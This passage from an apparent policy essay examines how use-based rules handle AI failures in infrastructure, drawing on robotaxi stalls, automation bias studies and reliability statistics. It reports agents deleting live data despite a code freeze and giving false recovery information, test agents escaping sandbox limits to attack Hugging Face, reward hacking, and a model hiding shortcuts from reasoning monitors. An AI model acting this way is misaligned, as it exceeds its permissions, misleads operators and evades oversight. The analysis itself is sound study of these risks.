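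凤凰网 attributes the failure to a loss of communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stops the car where it is. The police initially found only a "system fault". Baidu had not published the specific cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so 凤凰网's explanation may need revising.

The Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi permits for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). When Baidu's service returned to Wuhan in August, it covered only some outer districts. If the cars stop again, fewer people will be stuck behind them, but the restriction does nothing to prevent the cars from stopping.

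A draft national standard goes further and would require a self-driving system to control the car sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This is still a use-based rule, because it applies to systems that drive cars. If it had been in force in March and Baidu had met it, the cars could probably have pulled over. Rules on a particular use can therefore set requirements for a system's design and prevent a known failure from happening again.

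### Agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a forum for software companies, was trying out Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code. Nine days in, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the blog The Greek Courier (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to make any changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he did restore it, and that he was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options.

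The freeze was an instruction, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating customers' development databases from those holding live data. It also improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

A legislature is very unlikely to forbid the use of AI to write software for a business forum, and this use would remain legal even under severe restrictions on AI in critical infrastructure. The fault lay in how Replit had connected the agent to the database. A rule that no AI agent may delete live data without approval would have prevented the loss, but that rule would limit the agent's access, whatever the agent was used for. A utility that let a coding agent change both its test system and its live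 control software would run the same risk with more at stake.

Amazon had an incident of this kind in December 2025, although it disputes what happened. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, whose report The Decoder summarises.

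Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because someone had misconfigured the access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also stressed that the incident affected only one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Amazon called AI's involvement "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that AI tools made mistakes more often.

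Both accounts could be true. The misconfigured controls made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. An engineer with the same access might have done so too, but most would hesitate before deleting a system that customers were using. Amazon is right that conventional automation also fails. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a separate AWS outage on a bug in its automation software.

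Many countries count cloud computing as critical infrastructure, so a legislature could require a person to approve every change that an AI agent makes to a live cloud service. Such a rule might have prevented the deletion, provided the person read the request. The EU's high-risk category probably would not have covered Kiro, since a coding tool is not intended as a safety component. Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, with little detail on what they are.

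In October 2026, another AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire upcoming season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count doesn't measure how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the tasks they completed without trouble.

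### Little evidence from power and water

All of these failures happened on roads or in software. There is much less evidence of general-purpose AI malfunctioning in working electricity and water systems, and writers on the subject often use hypothetical examples, such as Bailey's heat wave and "optimal" power cut. The real events he cites are the Texas power crisis of 2021, which he says was not caused mainly by AI, and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which involved conventional automation.

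The review by Thapa and colleagues shows the same gap. After screening, they kept 226 sources, most from between 2015 and January 2026. They used 157 of these to cover new abilities to attack or defend infrastructure, but only 23 to cover how failures spread from one system to another, where they call the evidence sparse. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often failures occur. The review also excludes safety failures unrelated to security, so it could miss malfunctions that involve no attack.

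There are several possible reasons for the gap. Utilities may be using these systems mostly for advice and paperwork, where a mistake does little harm. They may have good fallbacks. Failures may also be happening without anyone outside the company hearing about them. The companies in the better-known cases withheld information. Waymo did not disclose its staffing ratio, Baidu had not explained its failure five months later, and Amazon never released its internal report on the December interruption. A water utility that switched to manual dosing for an hour would have even less reason to publicize it.

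The mechanisms behind these failures could also occur in power and water systems. A grid controller can depend on a remote server just as a taxi can, and a maintenance agent can have more access than it needs. The case for expecting such failures rests on these similarities rather than on a record of accidents, so the robotaxi failures don't show that AI is about to cause blackouts.

### Common-cause failure

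A single robotaxi that stops when its software can't handle a situation is usually behaving safely. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily says that San Francisco's rules require driverless cars to stop as a fallback. The rule makes sense for one car, because other drivers can go round it. But when a hundred cars stop on a city's main roads within the same few minutes, they block other traffic, including ambulances.

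When several systems fail together because they share a component, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. In Wuhan the shared component was apparently the connection to Baidu's cloud, and in San Francisco it was the queue for remote help. In each city, a single company ran the whole fleet and could see all its cars stop. A shared component is harder to notice when the systems belong to different organisations, such as utilities using products that come from different suppliers but are built on the same general-purpose model.

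An invented example shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose 20 utilities each use an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, each utility has a failure about every three years, and its neighbours can send help because they are almost certainly unaffected.

Now suppose that 5% of each utility's failures come from a flaw in a model that all 20 share, and that this flaw disables them all on the same day. Reliability engineers call this 5% the *beta factor*. Each utility still fails on 1 day in 1,000, but the shared flaw disables all 20 on 1 day in 20,000 (0.05 × 1/1,000), or about once every 55 years on average. The table shows the average wait for a day on which several utilities fail.

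| Utilities failing on the same day | If all failures are independent | If 5% come from the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 15 years | 12 years |
| At least 3 | 2,400 years | 54 years |
| At least 10 | 15 billion trillion years | 55 years |

The average wait for ten independent systems to fail at once is about a trillion times the age of the universe, but sharing a model cuts that to 55 years. Because this is an average, the failure could also happen much sooner.

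The figures depend on the assumptions. The wait would be about 270 years if the shared model caused 1% of failures, and about 14 years if it caused 20%. Real utilities would use the model for different tasks, so a flaw might disable only six of them. Those with a working manual mode might still supply water without the AI. Sharing a model also lets the developer repair every copy at once, much as Waymo updated its whole fleet after the blackout.

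An inspector who visited one utility could not tell from its failures whether it shared a model with others. It would have three or four failures in ten years either way, and if it did share a model, there would be about a five in six chance that none of them came from the shared flaw. The inspector could examine all 20 utilities one at a time, find each acceptably reliable, and approve an arrangement that will one day cause all of them to fail at once.

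Rules that judge uses one at a time also fail to account for failures that coincide. The EU's high-risk rules classify each system by its own purpose, and each supplier shows that its own product complies. A rule that allows a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at one utility allows the same rate at all 20, whether or not they fail at the same time. Limits on what an AI system may control have a similar weakness. A company can add up the limits it has set at its own sites, but no utility can add up the limits set by all the others.

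A regulator could try to count how many utilities rely on each model by asking them, but many utilities would struggle to answer. Thapa and colleagues note that tools for listing the components of an AI system are immature, and that suppliers often tell operators little about what their products contain. A utility might have bought its dosing system from one company and its maintenance assistant from another without learning that both send queries to the same model.

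Thapa and colleagues worry mostly about attackers here, since someone who compromised a popular model could reach many operators through it. But a flaw the developer introduced by accident would spread the same way, and an unusual event would also affect many operators at once. If a heat wave is outside the training data for one utility, it is probably outside the training data for its neighbours too, and it reaches them all in the same week.

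The obvious precaution is for utilities to use different models. Suppose ten of the 20 use one model and ten use another, and each model causes shared failures at the same rate as before. One group or the other would then fail about every 27 years, twice as often as all 20 did when they used the same model. But if the two models' flaws were independent, all 20 would fail together only about once in 1.1 million years.

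There is evidence that the flaws are not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to agree more, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

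Kim and colleagues tested the models on benchmark questions and on screening job applications, which are very different from running a waterworks, and models that give the same wrong answers won't necessarily break down together. But even a small overlap in failures would greatly increase the risk. If one in ten of the failures that disabled one group of utilities also disabled the other, all 20 would fail together about once in 550 years instead of once in 1.1 million. The utilities would lose most of the protection they expected from buying different products from different developers.

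## What testing and human oversight can establish

The failure rates in the example of the 20 utilities were invented, and a real regulator would need evidence for such figures. Laws that permit a risky use of AI generally rely on testing to provide that evidence and on human oversight to catch whatever the tests miss. How well this works depends largely on how rare the failures have to be.

### How much a clean record proves

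Suppose engineers run the waterworks' dosing system for n hours and never see it fail. Let p be its chance of failing in any one hour. The chance that it gets through a single hour is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets through all n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The higher the failure rate, the luckier the engineers must have been. To find the rate at which their clean record would have been a 1 in 20 fluke, solve

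e^(−pn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. The true rate may be far lower, but we cannot conclude that from the failure-free hours alone.

A record of 30,000 hours without a failure therefore supports a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 per hour. One unit running day and night would take 3.4 years to reach 30,000 hours. At the maximum rate, a system would fail about once every 14 months. That might be acceptable if the failure wastes some electricity, but not if it poisons a town.

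A regulator might want much more, as aviation shows. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most quoted requirement for airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The table shows what it would take to demonstrate by testing that a system meets this requirement.

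| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Littlewood and Strigini made this argument for software in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli of NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running, the wait would be 114 years. They added that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

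Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has worked so far will go on working. They found that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for any period without failure has an even chance of running for the same period again. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore 50%. Anyone who expects a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test must have more or less expected them before the test began.

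Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because testers find the frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

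A supplier's reputation gives only limited assurance about its next product. If all ten of its earlier products met the requirement, and the buyer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too. A mathematical proof could in principle replace much of the testing, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

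#### Faster tests and lower targets

Systems that make few decisions are an important exception. If the dosing system chooses a dose once an hour, and a computer can simulate each choice in a tenth of a second, then 1,000 computers could simulate 3 billion hours of operation in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli recognised that their argument might not apply to very slow systems for this reason, though they thought few real-time systems would be slow enough.

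Cheaper computing has since made simulation much more practical. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that this had eased the old limit, but thought that testing was now limited by whether anyone could trust the test set-up. For the waterworks, someone would have to invent 3 billion hours of believable storms, leaks and broken sensors. They would also need a program that could recognise a wrong dose every time, and such a program might make the AI unnecessary.

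The target failure rate does not always have to be one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that human surgeons make mistakes often enough that a moderately reliable robot could lower the risk to patients. In 2011 they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit for all software. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. A regulator might reasonably accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per hour for scheduling pumps, as long as it says openly that it has chosen this level of risk.

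### When the count starts again

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is the same in every hour and that the results of different hours are independent. It also assumes that the test conditions resemble those in service, that someone notices every failure and that the system stays the same throughout.

The last of these assumptions no longer holds once the software is updated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that evidence for a reliability claim has to come from the same version of the software. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue that a change did not affect most of the program. With a machine-learning component, according to the guide, reusing test data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the model well enough to say what has changed.

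If the developer updates the dosing model every month, each update resets the count to zero. A single waterworks never gets beyond about 730 hours, which supports a failure rate no lower than 1 in 240 per hour. Repairs reset the count too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that running the software for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix.

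Utilities can gather evidence faster by pooling their records. If 41 utilities ran the new version alongside the old one for a month, with staff ignoring its recommendations, they would collect 30,000 hours between them. A rule on use could require such a trial before each update. But the utilities would share the same month's weather, so a trial in a mild April would not show how any of the systems would perform in a flood. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example. They found that treating test results as independent can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

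New conditions can make the record irrelevant even if the software never changes. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20, but software that passes one test may still fail an easier one, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of one identifiable stress. So even 30,000 hours without a failure in mild weather are no guide to how a forecasting model will perform in a heat wave.

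#### Counting prompts

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of language models, with prompts in place of hours. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) starts from the rule of three. If a model gives no harmful answer to 299 independent prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that it gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 prompts of that kind. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is more than large enough for this.

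Kaur uses these figures to defend testing against people who think it almost worthless. Testing gives strong evidence about common harms, which would probably show up somewhere in 520 answers, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. If one model misbehaves twice as often as another, but still less than about once in 70,000 prompts, a clean result on 100,000 prompts won't even double the odds that the tester has the better model.

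Running more prompts takes a lot of work, so Kaur recommends sharper tests instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of skilled testers could get a harmful answer out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt by that team would be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But testers can only run a test this sharp if they know roughly what they are looking for, which makes unexpected failures hard to test for. Kaur's calculation also becomes unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

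### People who check the machine

A person who reviews every recommendation might catch failures that testing missed. But a reviewer who catches nine wrong recommendations out of ten makes harmful failures only ten times rarer, and reducing the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion requires making them 100,000 times rarer. Experiments suggest that even nine out of ten is optimistic.

The main problem with human oversight is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when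 it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The product was fake and its error rate was high, so the effect may be smaller in hospitals. It could also be larger, because staff who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

Experiments with language models have produced similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Around 70% chose to use the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic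 reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a lower rate of automation bias. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong judgement to a correct one 29 times. The 7% looks milder than the mammogram result partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

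*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a study in which members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, used a decision aid to identify aircraft. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Human oversight therefore also carries the risk that operators will overrule correct recommendations.

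Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend a great deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to rush. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks from their own work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that detected no influence of the chatbot's assessments on physicians' notes. That is some evidence against blind copying, although it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a serious error. Control-room engineers are experts with a lot at stake, so they may well do better than the online workers, but the radiologists were experts too.

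Better design can help people catch errors. In another trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the answers, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it would be least useful against mistakes that most models make.

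#### Lost skill and too little time

A reviewer also has to know the job well enough to spot a mistake, and relying on AI may erode that knowledge. Researchers at four Polish clinics studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

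The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI, and the fall in detection was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The researchers compared two periods, so another change between them may explain the fall. It appeared within about three months, which seems fast for experts to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive. Either lost skill or reduced attention would be a problem for a utility whose emergency plan is to switch off the AI and run the plant by hand.

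Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene. Suppose two battery controllers are overcorrecting for each other once a second, and the engineer on duty needs 15 seconds to notice the swings, work out the cause and disconnect one controller. By then each controller has made 15 more corrections.

More information may not help the engineer work faster. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of AI alerts can overload the people it is supposed to help, and that stress narrows attention in a crisis.

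#### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Green found that the evidence mostly suggests they cannot. People defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they overrule them, they often make the decision worse.

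Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. A requirement for human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and gives the public a false sense of security. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong. Green would therefore hold the agency responsible for the decision to use the algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

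Green wrote about government decisions on people, which differ in some ways from decisions in a control room. A grid operator soon finds out whether the power stayed on, whereas a judge who jails someone on an algorithm's advice never learns what that person would have done if released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. These are good reasons to adopt Green's demand for evidence without assuming that oversight always fails.

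A utility could collect such evidence by planting wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many its staff accept. The rule of three applies here too, so the staff would have to catch about 300 errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. Few would manage it, but a regulator that asked for the results would still learn how reliably the staff catch errors.

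### Safeguards that contain no AI

Defenders of rules on use have a good answer to these problems. With the right equipment around it, an AI system can fail without doing much harm. For instance, a spring holds a pressure relief valve shut until the water pressure in the pipe is high enough to push it open. The valve protects the pipe whatever caused the excess pressure, just as having no cable between an AI system and the circuit breakers prevents the system from operating them, whatever caused it to fail.

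Littlewood and Strigini thought one way to avoid the problem they raised was to design a plant so that its safety never depends on software being extraordinarily reliable. They cited British guidance for nuclear power, under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

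Testing the AI and the valve separately takes far less time than testing them together. Suppose tests have shown that the AI lets the pressure rise dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours, and that the valve sticks at most once in 10,000 openings. A pipe would then burst at most once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Confirming that rate by testing them together would take 300 million hours. Testing them separately takes 30,000 hours for the AI and 30,000 openings for the valve, which would take three weeks at one opening a minute.

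Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the valve and the AI fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered independence a reasonable assumption for physically separate hardware that wears out or breaks, but not for two programs. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A second AI model is therefore a much weaker safeguard for the first than a spring-loaded valve.

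The way the utility runs the plant can also make the valve lose its independence from the AI. If the AI schedules the valve's maintenance, one bad forecast could both raise the pressure and leave the valve rusted shut. An electronic cut-off could likewise fail along with the AI if both rely on the same faulty sensor, or if the AI can change the setting at which the cut-off acts.

Physical safeguards work best when engineers know the dangerous state in advance and can measure it directly, and when a device can end it quickly without creating a new danger. High pressure in a pipe meets these conditions. Too much chlorine also meets them to some extent, and the utility can install a dosing pump that is too small to deliver a poisonous amount. A legislature could require equipment like this for a permitted use, and for such dangers the requirement would probably prevent more harm than another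 thousand hours of testing.

#### Harm through information

A relay can measure current, but it can't check whether advice is true. Thapa and colleagues describe a grid company whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action because someone has tampered with the documents it reads. A tired operator with incomplete information accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. An outdated manual could have the same effect without any attacker.

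The action might even change the grid's protection settings, which determine when the relays trip. The relays would then operate as set but fail to protect the line. Locking those settings would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent a wrong diagnosis from sending the only repair crew to the wrong substation.

#### Slow drift

Some harm builds up without any reading looking dangerous. Suppose an AI system saves money by keeping the water slightly more acidic than before. Every measurement stays within its limit, so no cut-off triggers. After two years, the water has corroded old pipes and begun to carry lead into people's homes.

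An engineer who foresaw the problem could test for lead at the tap or set a tighter limit on the yearly average. But someone has to think of the danger first, as with the fire brigade's reserve. When harm is slow, an inspector at least has time to find it.

#### No safe state

A cut-off needs something safe to fall back to. If the AI puts too little chlorine in the water, an automatic valve can shut off the supply, and the water towers may keep the taps running for some hours. After that, the hospital and the fire hydrants have no water. The utility might do better to keep pumping and tell everyone to boil their water, but a person has to make that decision.

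On the grid, too, whether it is safe to disconnect a line depends on the state of all the others. A relay protects an overloaded line by disconnecting it, but the current then moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

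## Why loss of control escapes rules on use

In nearly every failure described so far, somebody could still stop the AI. Waymo's staff retrieved stalled cars manually, and an engineer can disconnect a battery or dose the water by hand. Loss of control begins when people can no longer rely on being able to stop the AI, and this may happen at a stage that rules on use do not cover.

### Two definitions and three degrees

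Two definitions of loss of control, both negotiated at length by experts and officials, differ in how severe the loss must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

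The two definitions classify the case of the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database differently. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, so on a literal reading of the Code he had lost the ability to direct it reliably. But he had not lost control by the Safety Report's definition, because he could stop the agent. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research make this comparison and argue that the Code's drafters probably did not mean to include such small incidents. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category for risks with a significant impact on the EU market.

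They are probably right about the drafters, but the Code's wording has an advantage for a regulator. Officials can tell that a developer is failing to direct its model while there is still time to act, but they may not learn that there is no way to regain control until everyone has looked for one.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees in place of a single definition.

| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? | Example |
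|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Less than about $1.4 billion | Yes, fairly easily | An agent deletes a company's database |
| Bounded loss of control | More than that, but short of a permanent global catastrophe | Yes, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks staff out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow down |
| Strict loss of control | Total and permanent | No | Human extinction |

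Stix and colleagues derived these degrees from 130 works on the effects of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate how much harm the outcome would do. Eight of the 12 were bounded, four ended in human extinction and none was a deviation, so they conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control. That inference is weak, since people who write scenarios to warn of disasters have little reason to describe small ones.

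Cost is also a rough measure. The $1.4 billion cutoff comes from a US government threshold for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation, but the government's threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure is only $100 million. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore count only as a deviation. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for how severe a scenario was and how hard it was to stop. Both definitions would cover an AI system that nobody can shut down but that has done no damage yet, so their scale has no proper place for a case it should include.

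The shortage of concrete scenarios is a particular problem for rules on use, because a legislature cannot forbid dangerous uses without knowing what they are. Of the 40 published scenarios, 28 are too vague even about the outcome.

### Four premises

The case against relying on rules on use to prevent loss of control has four premises:

1. The properties that would make a model dangerous in this way form while its developer is training it.
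2. Operators generally cannot detect those properties.
3. A rule on use binds people only when they supply or operate AI for a regulated purpose.
4. Harm can begin outside such uses, while a developer trains, tests or internally deploys a model, or in a use that the law classes as low-risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect deception and misalignment, if these arise, to do so largely during training. The problem might not appear until a waterworks uses the model, but its cause would already be part of the model. They add that users may themselves be in danger. If a model blackmails or defrauds the people who use it, it makes little sense to place the legal duties on them.

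The third premise follows from the definition of a use-based rule. The fourth is an empirical claim. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* makes part of it, arguing that product regulation doesn't cover a developer that loses control of a model it has deployed internally.

If the first two premises are true, a waterworks could obey every condition on use and still install a dangerous model. The last two, if true, mean that the danger may arise where there is no waterworks to regulate. Either pair is enough to leave a gap in rules on use, so a defender of those rules has to answer both pairs.

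### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It gave many of the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents got round both restrictions during training, and that an internal team noticed signs of this in late May. The security team did not learn how significant those signs were. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and when the team rebuilt it, they unknowingly wiped a message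 board that the agents had been keeping there.

OpenAI then resumed a test of hacking ability in which each agent had to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. To find out what the models could do, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed when they set up a new message board.

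*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and most of them joined on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters.

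The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to pass their test. Many already had the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. The program did not check how they had got the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

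Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and focused on the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier episodes in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, so the account of those events comes from OpenAI.

Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. Under the Code's definition, OpenAI lost control for several days, because it was not directing the agents and did not know it needed to stop them. Under the Safety Report's definition, it did not lose control, because it could end the test once it understood what was happening. In Apollo's terms, the break-in was probably a deviation. In 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that experts generally thought AI could not yet cause loss of control. OpenAI now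 calls this incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make such incidents possible.

### Where dangerous properties come from

OpenAI's review of its training records supports the first premise. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, the agents tried more and more often to find hidden files, inspect system settings and contact one another without permission. Training rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a software package, broke into the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI says only that such rewards "may have contributed" to what happened in July. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that somebody had warned the company its training approach could lead to incidents like this.

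Google has described a smaller and clearer case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating. In one training run, Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

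The model had become harder to catch, but anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it had become much more honest. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A shortcut on a training task is much less serious than loss of control, but the error changed how far people could trust the model's account of itself, and it happened entirely within the developer's training process.

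Other evidence shows that a model's behaviour depends on more than its training. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. This supports the argument that safety is not a property of models at all. The agents' conduct in July also depended on what they read. Some saw the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another had doubts about attacking Hugging Face but dropped them when a fellow agent posted "GO".

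So the first premise should be weaker. Training gives a model tendencies, and the setting largely determines how often they show. This weaker premise may still be enough when a developer runs many agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. Suppose 1 agent in 10 would misbehave, and good safeguards cut this to 1 in 1,000. Among 20,000 agents, 20 would still misbehave, and just one agent started the main message board.

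### What an operator can detect

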